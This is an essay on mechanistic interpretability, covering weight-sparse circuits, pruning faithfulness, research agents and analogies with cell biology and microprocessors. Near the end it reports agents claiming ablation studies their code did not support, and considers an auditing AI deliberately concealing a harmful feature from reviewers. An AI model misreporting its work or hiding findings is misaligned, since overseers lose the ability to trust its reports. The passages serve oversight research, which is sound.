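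In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its prediction. The median circuit had 12 neurons. But each circuit explains only one prediction on one prompt, and leaves the attention heads in place. The model may be most useful for testing other methods, because its MLP layers have known units for those methods to find. Transcoders recovered these units much better than sparse autoencoders, though far from perfectly.

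### Whether the pruned circuit is the model's own

Gao's essay describes two limitations of the work on weight sparsity. Holding unused nodes at their average is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, and neurons or connections picked at random from the model are generally much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits.

In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much harder for a circuit to keep working when unused nodes took values from other text, as causal scrubbing requires. Causal scrubbing also requires activations to be interchangeable. They tested a version of this requirement by allowing each node only two values, which worked for many tasks but not all. For example, a node that distinguishes between no list, a list and a nested list needs at least three values.

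*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows how much the weaker test can miss. Drori trained two-layer models on children's stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word after "when leo went to the woods," must be "is", but after the same sentence about Rita it must be "when". This circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate. The circuit for choosing the right pronoun, which the model had learned to do, had about ten. Nothing in the stories would teach a model the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled its circuit from parts that do other things.

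Circuits for real tasks had similar faults. In the full model, one head attends to the name to choose the pronoun, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to everything and works only because its remaining channels respond to names and no other words. Another node responds to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned circuit.

The most worrying result comes from Drori, who pruned a model using only sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the two people have different genders. A circuit can get the pronoun right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that followed that rule, and these circuits almost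 always failed on same-gender sentences.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The problem arises partly because removing nodes shrinks the residual stream. The step that rescales the stream then amplifies whatever is left, so a few weak contributions can determine the answer. Holding the scale at its original value produced larger circuits but didn't reliably fix their behaviour on new sentences. Drori also set unused nodes to zero, which may have worsened the problem. In a reply, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition suggested having an adversary choose which unused nodes to ablate, so that a circuit can't depend on a particular combination of them being absent.

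These results make the sixteenfold difference in size uncertain, because that figure depends on the pruning method. It could be too high or too low, and nobody will know until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter test. The other evidence for sparse models, the bracket circuit, doesn't depend on the pruning method because the circuit correctly predicted mistakes in the full model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without choosing tasks first. They removed each weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short Python functions describing when the weight matters. To pass, a function had to meet two conditions reliably on new text. Restoring the weight only where the function applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance,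 and restoring it everywhere else had to recover at most 25%.

By this standard, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had an explanation, compared with about 10% in a sparse model trained on children's stories, 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70M, which is also dense. Sparse training clearly helps, but 85% of the sampled weights in the best model still have no short description that passes. Some of these have effects too small to measure and may not matter much, but even among weights with large effects, about a quarter passed. The descriptions that pass also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

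### Bridges to a dense model

Studying a sparse model explains how that model works, but people mostly want explanations of the dense models they use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them. Before every attention and MLP layer, one map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts the sparse model's activations into the dense model's.

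Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids of the two models, with early layers from one and later layers from the other, for making the same predictions as the dense model. With four layers of each kind, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures, but the method trains only on those that switch models once.

The researchers tested the bridges by changing one node in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. In a test with a four-layer dense model, the text used a double quote, but they set the sparse model's quote type node to the value it would have for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a node for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

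These experiments show that a node in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that matters in the dense one. A linear probe can also find such directions, so this falls well short of showing that the two models use the same circuit. To add to the understanding of a model in use, the sparse circuit would have to predict what happens in the dense model when someone ablates or changes each step, including which changes have no effect. Hybrids that switch between the two models many times should also perform well, because otherwise small translation errors may be hiding parts of the dense model's computation. The most convincing evidence would be a new mistake that researchers first predict from the sparse circuit and then find in the dense model, as they did within one model for brackets.

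Training a bridged model to cover everything a leading model does would take too much compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest training one on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusals. This could be useful, but it makes the explanation harder to extend. Two bridged models trained on different texts would have different nodes, and someone would have to work out how a circuit in one connects to a circuit in the other.

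### Making existing models sparser

Other researchers have tried modifying dense models instead of training sparse ones from scratch, but simply deleting weights doesn't seem to be enough to make circuits smaller. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more distinct groups, but the circuits for recognising particular classes had slightly more nodes than before. This result is compatible with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's models are far sparser and learn under that constraint from early on. But it does mean that sparse networks don't necessarily have simple circuits.

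Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, had more success with attention. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter model while penalising every connection between positions in the text, until only 0.44% remained. Its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. On the illustrative curve from the previous section, that small increase is equivalent to losing about three-quarters of the training compute. In the two models they studied, circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections.

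Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones, which gives a layer of new units with few connections on either side. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way. Errors built up across the layers, giving a loss of 3.90, but adjusting the remaining weights reduced it to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 after training on over 100 times as much text. However, only about 68% of the weights in each model were zero, so this doesn't show that the method could replace training at OpenAI's much higher levels of sparsity.

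*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) shrinks the circuit for one behaviour at a time. The method repeatedly removes the circuit's least important connections and trains a small add-on so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's outputs. It undoes any removal that lowers accuracy too much or makes the model noticeably worse on other text. Across four behaviours and eight models of up to 4 billion parameters, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those found by a standard search of the unmodified model.

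Some of these circuits are small enough for a computer to test every subset of their connections. A circuit with 13 connections, for example, has 8,192 subsets. Of 19 circuits tested this way, 11 needed every connection. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the method kept 24 attention heads, 17 of which already had documented roles. A comparable circuit from the unmodified model had 61 heads, 36 of which had no documented role.

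The modified model may reproduce the original outputs but compute them differently. Encouragingly, the condensed circuits predicted the original model's errors better than standard circuits of the same size did in 10 of 11 cases. But each behaviour gets its own add-on, so circuits for two behaviours belong to two different modified models. Before joining the circuits, researchers would have to condense both behaviours in the same model and check that neither circuit had changed.

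## Repeated structure and automation as routes to large models

Sparse training and condensation make individual circuits smaller, but a large model still contains many of them. A model with 200 billion parameters has an estimated four million pieces to explain. Even if each piece took only one day, far less than the curve detectors took, 1,000 people would need 4,000 days to explain them all.

In his 2023 talk, Olah was more optimistic about solving the problem of scale than about solving superposition. The pieces of a network may repeat, so that one explanation covers many of them, and AI may be able to do much of the analysis.

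### Feature families

A feature family is a set of features that differ only in the value of some parameter. The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 form a family whose parameter is orientation, so changing the angle in a description of one detector gives a description of another.

The saving is larger for the connections. Suppose ten early curve detectors feed ten full ones, and the orientations in each set are evenly spaced around the circle. The detectors are connected by 100 grids of weights, but apart from a rotation, each grid depends only on the angle between the two detectors it connects, so there are ten different grids to understand. Olah and colleagues compare this to a compiled program that contains many copies of the same function. A reader who notices the copies needs to explain the function only once.

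Some families have two parameters. Colour-contrast detectors, for example, vary in orientation and hue, and each responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Rotating a detector for red on the left and green on the right by 180 degrees gives the same detector as swapping its two colours, so twelve orientations and twelve hues give 72 different detectors rather than 144.

To test their account of these families, Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. They did not tune it and its accuracy was very poor, but it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. The design guaranteed rotated copies but did not determine which features would be copied, so the match is some evidence that the researchers had identified real families.

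Researchers can also use a family to decide where to look for missing features, such as those Gorton found in the gaps between the curve detectors. Gorton's sparse autoencoder split a neuron that responds to two differently oriented curves into a detector for each curve and a third feature that responds to both. The third feature weakened as the sparsity penalty increased, which suggests that it was partly a product of the method.

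There is much less evidence of families of features in language models. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah imagines families for famous people or emotions, but his existing example is a set of neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. One such neuron might respond to "die" in German, where it means "the", but not in English. These neurons have similar descriptions, but the curve detectors are a family in a stronger sense because their weights also follow a rule. Without such a rule, understanding how a model recognises one German word would not tell us which weights to expect for another.

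### Recurring wiring patterns

A motif is a wiring pattern that recurs in circuits with different functions. In one motif, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases", a network detects separate cases and then combines them. InceptionV1 does this with dog heads facing left and right. Someone who recognises this pattern elsewhere knows to look for the separate cases and to check whether they inhibit each other.

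Another pattern appears in InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, as often occurs where an object meets a blurred background. The network builds these detectors from neurons that don't depend on orientation, using weights that rotate from one detector to the next. Other neurons combine colour-contrast detectors of every orientation into a detector for one colour surrounded by another. Their weights follow the same pattern with the inputs and outputs exchanged, so a researcher who understands how the network builds oriented detectors from unoriented ones also knows what to expect in the reverse case.

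The induction circuit is the clearest motif in language models. It recurs within the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) and, in a similar form, in the set-or-string circuit of OpenAI's sparse model. Researchers who recognize the motif don't have to start over, but they still have to find out what the heads match and copy in each case.

### Branch specialization

In some networks, a layer has several branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. Related neurons tend to gather in the same branch. Researchers first saw this in AlexNet, a 2012 image network whose developers split its early layers in two to train it on two graphics processors. Black-and-white edge detectors formed in one half and colour detectors in the other.

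In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) found stronger examples in InceptionV1. All nine detectors for black and white against colour in layer 3a are in a branch with only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If each had a one in eight chance of being there, the probability of all nine being there would be (1/8)⁹, or less than one in 100 million. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related features are in a branch with a fifth of the neurons, and the same calculation gives (1/5)³⁰, or about one in 10²¹. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the pattern, but that could hardly explain such small probabilities.

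Both branches also use larger filters than their neighbours, which may suit certain features. But filter size can't be the whole explanation, since the branch in 3a has no curve detectors and the equivalent branch in 3b has no colour detectors. Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in training. Once the start of a branch contains a few curve features, later neurons in that branch can use them, so training favours forming more curve features at the start.

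Branches may only make an existing organisation easier to see. When Voss and colleagues analysed the sizes of the weights between the first two layers of unbranched networks, the strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones. The second strongest seemed to separate fine-detail neurons from coarse-detail ones. This suggested that a layer with more than two branches would sort its neurons by both properties, and a small network with four branches roughly did.

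If large language models had a similar organisation, researchers could divide them into regions and study one at a time. Olah said in the talk that researchers don't see this organisation in language models, and see less of it in the later layers of image models. He blamed superposition, because a network that overlaps features benefits from overlapping unrelated ones, which would mix the regions together. If the neurons of recent models are as clean as Cammarata argues, the pattern may now be easier to find. But the weights between neurons still pass through the residual stream, which *Branch Specialization* predicted would be unusually polysemantic.

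Mixture-of-experts models do have explicit branches, but their neurons can look specialised partly because the router has already sorted the text, as inneratom-ai found.

### The same features in different models

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appear in at least four image networks with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They also appear in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

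Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons can respond to many of the same images without representing the same feature, as a fur detector and a dog-body detector might. To show that a circuit is universal, researchers would have to identify its features in several models and then find the same pattern of weights connecting those features in each model.

Evidence for universality in language models is mixed. The matching groups for the Dallas question in Llama and Claude support it, although Arora and colleagues were looking for them. Researchers have also described similar IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. But in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked one of the Pythia circuit's "previous token" heads on 150 ordinary texts and found that it gave the most attention to the previous token only 42% of the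 time. Shared labels can therefore make two circuits seem more alike than they are. Even for modular addition, researchers disagree about whether small networks use the same algorithm.

Universality matters because companies replace their models often. If it holds, work on one model gives researchers a head start on the next, but otherwise they may have to start again with every important model.

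### Whether circuits spread out as models grow

Repetition would help less if each circuit had more components in a larger model. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Venkatesh (2026) describes the evidence as mixed in *Architecture, Not Scale*. Standard techniques still worked on a model this large, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represented.

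Venkatesh argues that the type of attention matters more than model size. In standard attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads compute separate queries but share keys and values, which saves memory. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which six or seven heads share each set of keys and values.

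The tasks were IOI, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, choosing the most damaging each time, and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage.

| Model | IOI | Repeated sequence | Facts known to all three models in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
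| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The paper gives both figures for facts in the smallest Qwen model. The smallest Pythia model could not continue repeated sequences at all, so its count for that task means little.

The Pythia results alone show that circuits don't simply spread out as models grow. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, the number of heads fell from 135 in the smallest Pythia to 36 and then to four in the largest. On the shared facts, the number fell from 135 in the smallest model, or 94% of its heads, to 93 in the largest, or 9% of its heads.

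The comparison between Pythia and Qwen is harder to interpret. Removing one shared set of keys and values affects all the heads that use it, so six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could disable 42 heads, more than the 28 needed in the largest Pythia. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both IOI and facts was in the first layer, where damage might disrupt almost anything the model does later. Ablating a random head in a middle layer did no harm, but that doesn't rule out such general disruption from ablating the first-layer head. A better control would check whether the first-layer ablation also ruins the model's predictions on ordinary text.

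The models were also bad at IOI. Pythia-6.9B's logit difference of 0.55 means odds of only 1.7 to 1 in favour of the right name, compared with about 35 to 1 for GPT-2 small in the original study. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and methods, and that separating these effects would require matched models with each type of attention.

If the result holds up, it is good news, because most leading models use grouped-query attention or something similar. But the number of heads needed to break a behaviour doesn't show how many are needed to explain it, because a single head may be essential to a computation that mostly happens elsewhere. In the model families without mixture-of-experts that inneratom-ai tested, larger models needed more neurons to predict a token, regardless of the trend in attention heads.

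### From neuron descriptions to research agents

Researchers first automated individual steps of the work. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model describe neurons based on the text that activated them. People still chose the experiment, and the model only interpreted the results.

That year Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits. Their method, ACDC, starts with all the connections between a model's components, tests them by activation patching and discards those that hardly affect the task. Later methods estimate the importance of each connection instead of testing it, which is much faster. All these methods produce a list of parts and connections, and a person still has to work out what the parts do.

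Research agents are language models that choose experiments, write and run the code, and revise their hypotheses based on the results. Goodfire's *You and your research agent* (2025) describes a test run in which an agent found a surprisingly useful direction for removing weights from an image model and reducing unwanted memorisation. By 2026, Goodfire was using agents to describe neurons in bulk.

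### How often the agents are right

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers whose circuits were known because researchers had trained them to follow particular programs. The agent received the circuit and a few example inputs and outputs, and had to explain each component and work out the overall task.

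One transformer computes what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". Given c, x, a, it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3. The agent noticed that the first MLP layer's output differed between "x" and other symbols, and guessed that the layer detects "x". To test this, the agent planned to patch the layer's activations from "x" onto other symbols and vice versa. If the guess was right, the fractions should change as if the symbols themselves had changed. When a test refutes a guess, the agent proposes another, up to three times per component.

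The agents had to sort components into five broad types, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 79% right. Always choosing the most common type would have scored 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the overall task 83% of the time. Written descriptions of the components scored lower, at most 0.59 out of 1.

These scores don't show that the agents had verified their explanations. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Gemini still identified 69% of the tasks and Claude 65%, compared with 75% for Claude with testing, so many of the right answers must have been good guesses. The researchers also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without telling it how to proceed. It identified them as accurately as the structured agent did, although it intervened on the model in only 15 cases and in four inferred the answer from the examples without loading the model.

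The tests were usually weaker than the hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude's code ran 93% of the time, but its tests were less thorough. Newer models will probably make fewer coding mistakes, but an experiment can run without errors and still test the hypothesis poorly.

The ranking changed when Khan and colleagues turned to a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. Claude explained eight components correctly and two partly, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the small transformers, got seven wrong. It often mistook signals that accompanied the answer for causes of it. One circuit is a small sample, but the reversal is a good reason not to assume that success on artificial circuits carries over to real ones.

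Another problem with testing agents on published circuits is that the agents may already know the answers. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with those of human experts on six circuit analyses. The agent was competitive with the experts, but overall it did no better than the same model explaining a fixed set of results in one step. When asked directly, Claude could also recite the IOI circuit from memory, including individual head numbers.

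To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled values into the experimental results for IOI. The explanations became much worse only when shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent therefore used the results to some extent, but it could have succeeded with so much noise either by relying on memory or by finding the remaining signal.

The human explanations weren't a perfect standard either, as the previous token head showed, so Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't need them. It assumes that exchanging the weights of two heads with the same role should barely change the model's output. They scored groups of heads on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. Across five circuits, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averages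 ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, which was better than random grouping but usually worse than the experts. The experts' low scores suggest that even heads with the same published role differ in ways that matter.

Agents seem to have the most trouble with causal claims. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks involving sparse autoencoder features. The best configurations came close to human experts at finding features that distinguished a concept from similar ones, but were far behind them at using features to steer what a model wrote.

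According to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the bottleneck in 2025 moved from running experiments to reviewing AI agents' work and deciding whether to trust it. In some cases, agents reported ablation studies that their code did not support. The speaker proposes using other agents to check whether the work followed its plan, can be repeated and extends to new cases, though those agents would also need to be evaluated.

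### Relying on AI to audit AI

Olah would prefer interpretability to remain something people can do themselves, if possible. He compares automated interpretability to the proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. The proof used computers to check more cases than a person could, and many mathematicians find such a proof unsatisfying. Olah admits that his preference is partly aesthetic.

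Olah's more serious worry is that if people use AI to find out whether an AI system is safe, they also need to know whether the auditing AI is safe. He thinks there are probably ways around this, but that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. Interpretability would then add little protection when those methods fail.

The four colour theorem is easier in this respect. Its proof reduces the theorem to a definite list of cases, and anyone can write another program to check them. A neural network has no such list, and people may disagree about whether an explanation has left out something important.

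Olah suggests a middle ground in which AI speeds up the research but people verify the important parts. Khan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and add that failed or incomplete experiments should remain visible to the people reviewing the work. Dividing the work this way makes sense because checking an explanation can take much less work than finding it. Someone who would never have thought of the leave-one-out maximums in ARC's network can still check whether a particular neuron computes one.

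With millions of explanations, people could check only a sample. If they checked 300 chosen at random and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the explanations were wrong, but in a set of four million that could still mean almost 40,000 wrong explanations. Feature families would help. If an agent claimed that 1,000 features follow a single rule, a reviewer could choose any of them, predict its weights from the rule and compare the prediction with the model's actual weights.

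An agent's omissions are harder to check. Ruling out harmful features, as Olah hopes to do, requires a complete search, but a reviewer could confirm every explanation in the agent's report without discovering that it had left out a harmful feature. The agent might miss a feature because it has the same blind spot as the model under study, or it might conceal the feature deliberately. Researchers can test for omissions by planting known features in a model and counting how many the agent reports, but this works only if the planted features are as hard to find as natural ones and the agent can't tell them apart.

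## Comparison with cell biology and other hard systems

Feature families and research agents could greatly reduce the work of explaining a large model, but they don't show that anyone could explain one completely. Nobody has done so yet, so people who argue about whether it is possible have to reason from other complicated systems. Olah chose the cell, which is extremely hard to understand but which biologists now understand quite well.

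Cell biology shows that a system can be hard to understand without being impossible to understand, but it is weak evidence that we will succeed in understanding neural networks piece by piece. Cells come to mind because biology succeeded, and there are other systems whose parts people know perfectly but whose overall behaviour they can't explain or predict. To judge which of these a neural network resembles, we need to look at what knowing the parts has allowed people to do in each case.

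### Schwann's three claims

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also compare their work with the beginnings of cell biology. Besides making zoology more careful, microscopes revealed cells, a new kind of thing to study. X-ray crystallography later did the same for DNA. The team wondered whether visualisations of neurons might start a similar, though more modest, change.

In 1839, the physiologist Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells: that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both an entity in its own right and a building block of the organism, and that new cells form much as crystals do. The first two survive in modern biology. The third was "horribly wrong", as Olah and colleagues put it, because new cells form when existing ones divide.

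Olah and colleagues followed Schwann's example by making three deliberately speculative claims. They proposed that features are the fundamental units of networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even if it might turn out to be false.

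Schwann's case partly supports this, because a mistake about where cells come from didn't stop biologists from studying cells. But his other two claims didn't depend on the mistaken one. If the first claim about networks is wrong, the other two are undermined as well, because they are about circuits made of features. The first claim is still in dispute six years later. Some researchers divide networks into learned features, others into neurons and others into pieces of the weights, whereas Schwann's successors could see the boundaries of a plant cell under a microscope.

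### Computer models of a whole cell

By 2012, biologists knew enough about the parts of one very simple cell to try modeling the whole. In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) simulated the life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes. They used more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* reports that their program is nearly 3,000 pages long.

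The model divides the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and breaking down proteins, and represents each with a sub-model that uses whatever mathematics suits it. For each second of simulated time, every sub-model takes the current state of the cell, including the number of copies of each protein, and calculates its own changes independently. The program then updates the shared state and starts the next second.

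The model classed 284 genes as essential to the bacterium's survival and 117 as non-essential, and it agreed with experiments 79% of the time. If the true proportions are similar, guessing "essential" for every gene would be right about 71% of the time, so the model did only slightly better.

The joined model's result about the whole cell is more impressive. Simulated cells varied by 64% in how long they took to begin copying their DNA and by 38% in how long the copying took, but by only 9% in the length of the whole cycle. Cells that were slow to start had more time to stockpile the building blocks of DNA, so they copied it faster. Nobody had written this rule into any of the sub-models. Karr and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis about real cells.

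Wrong predictions were useful too. The model predicted that the bacterium would die without a gene called *lpdA*, but in experiments it survived and grew slowly. Karr and colleagues suspected that another enzyme was compensating for the missing gene, so they searched the genome for a similar sequence. They found a likely candidate, which would need only about 5% of its maximum capacity to account for the growth. This enzyme resembles the backup name movers in GPT-2, and the researchers found it because combining their explanations had produced a definite prediction that failed.

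The model also left a lot out. The processes it covers use less energy than real cells produce, and the paper gives the gap as 44% in its text and 56% in one of its captions. Karr and colleagues call the model a first draft.

*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) went further by also simulating where things are inside the cell. The cell was JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers had stripped of most of the genes it could do without. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's news release, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that one 105-minute cell cycle took six days to compute, and that the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. The simulation doesn't follow individual atoms. The researchers repeatedly refined it against experiments, so the close match in timing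 is only partly a prediction.

JCVI, the institute that built the cell, had earlier reported that 92 of its 493 genes had no known function. The simulation used placeholders for some genes with unknown functions, as CLÉiRIGh (2026) notes in *‘Virtual cell’ captures most-basic process of life*. The simulation still got the timing right, which is encouraging. But this also means that a good match doesn't show that the explanation includes everything important, and a small rise in a language model's loss has the same limitation.

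Other researchers have begun to build on the result. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* studies how the two copies of the DNA separate. Instead of modelling growth and replication again, it takes their timing from the average of 50 simulated cells. This is close to what Olah hopes for, which is that an account of the whole can be a starting point for further work on one part.

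A simulation can also succeed without explaining anything, as an exact copy of a network would. The cell models are different because people wrote each sub-model from what they knew about that process. They are more like the hand-written curve detectors, but they cover an entire system. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports a related disagreement among neuroscientists over whether large AI models trained to predict brain responses will help explain how brains work.

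In cell biology, explanations of the parts have added up to an approximate account of a whole cell. But the cells explained this way are among the simplest known, with about 500 genes each, whereas a large language model may have millions of pieces to explain.

### When a system can be studied in parts

Karr and colleagues could model each process separately because they assumed that the processes hardly affect one another within a single second. In 1962, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described such systems in general terms and called them nearly decomposable. The components within each part interact strongly, while the parts interact only weakly with each other. Each part behaves almost independently over a short time, but over a longer time the other parts affect it, mostly through their combined effect rather than the details of what each is doing.

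In a building with thick walls, for example, air mixes quickly within each room, while heat passes slowly between rooms. You can predict how the air in a room will mix over the next minute without considering the neighbouring rooms. To predict the room's temperature tonight, you need the average temperature of each neighbouring room, but not the temperature of every corner.

It isn't enough for each outside influence to be weak, because there may be a great many of them. Suppose the next state of a part, *x*, is

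next *x* = 0.5*x* + 0.001 × (sum of the states of all the other parts)

and every state is currently 1. With ten other parts, ignoring them changes the answer by 0.01, which hardly matters. With 10,000 others, it changes the answer by 10, which is 20 times the part's own contribution. If the influences had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. Whether someone can study the part by itself therefore depends on the number of weak influences and on how they combine. The unexplained small weights in InceptionV1 raise the same question, as do the small errors that weakened the proofs about transformers.

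Neurons in the same layer of a network don't affect one another, so a layer is rather like one second in the cell model. The difficulty comes at the next layer, where each neuron can depend on the output of every earlier one. A network is nearly decomposable only if most neurons depend strongly on a few earlier neurons and the other earlier neurons have little combined effect on them. The curve detectors came fairly close to this, but most neurons in the Alignment Research Center's 432-parameter network did not. Training a model with most of its weights fixed at zero can be seen as an attempt to force it to be nearly decomposable.

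In one respect, brains may be harder to understand piece by piece than neural networks. Rust argues in *Neuroscience needs a new paradigm* that feedback loops make it impossible to study the parts of the brain in isolation. A transformer has no such loops while it computes a single token, because information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. The model's output can affect earlier layers only when the model reads the text it has just written. Researchers can therefore trace the causes of one prediction backward and be sure that the search will end.

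### A worm, a radio and a microprocessor

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, but still nobody can predict everything the worm does. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (The Transmitter, 2026), an essay on building models of entire brains from their parts, proposes the worm for a "first actual attempt". The plan is to observe and control the worm's whole nervous system while it is active, and to map its molecules as well as its wiring.

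A wiring map leaves out much of what determines behaviour, including how strongly one neuron affects another and how each neuron responds to its inputs. The equivalent for a neural network would be a list of connections without weights. For most networks, this list would add little to a description of the architecture, and two networks with the same list could do completely different things. Researchers studying a neural network start with far more information than the worm's map contains, so the worm is a poor guide to what they can learn.

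Missing information is not the only obstacle. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik worked on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, when researchers were finding new components of it almost every week. In his essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagines biologists trying to understand a radio with their usual methods. They sort its components by appearance and break some to see which breakages stop the sound.

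*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2010), a blog post that shares its title with Lazebnik's paper, highlights his objection that removing components to learn what they do doesn't work for those that can be tuned. A radio that is merely set to the wrong frequency has no missing or broken parts. Removing the tuning component would show that it matters, but not what it should be set to. Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a more precise, quantitative language, like the one engineers use for circuits.

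His objection applies strongly to neural networks, where almost everything is a tunable component. Two neurons in the same layer usually have the same form and differ only in their weights, so they can't be sorted by appearance. Ablating a neuron doesn't show what the neuron does, just as removing the tuner doesn't show what the tuner does.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a real version of Lazebnik's thought experiment on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation could run old video games and record the state of every transistor and wire at every moment.

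Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as an animal's behaviours. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip. They analysed its wiring, disabled transistors one at a time, measured what individual transistors responded to, and looked for patterns in the activity of groups of transistors and of the whole chip.

It is clear what a good explanation of a chip looks like, and students routinely learn one. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using a few small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

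The neuroscience methods found plenty of structure but nothing like this explanation. Analysing the wiring sorted the transistors into several apparent types, some of which corresponded to real functions such as storing a value. But the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and Jonas and Kording were still far from explaining how it works. Disabling single transistors had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Some of the others stopped only one game. Transistors perform simple functions such as adding binary digits, and one game may need a function that another does not, so this result does not justify calling any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

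Interpretability researchers could easily make the same mistake with an attention head that matters for one task. GPT-2's head L10H7 first looked like part of a circuit for names, but turned out to suppress repetition in general. Jonas and Kording thought they would learn more from disabling transistors if they could make the processor repeat a single operation. Research on circuits partly does this by using narrow tasks, although even choosing between two names takes many operations.

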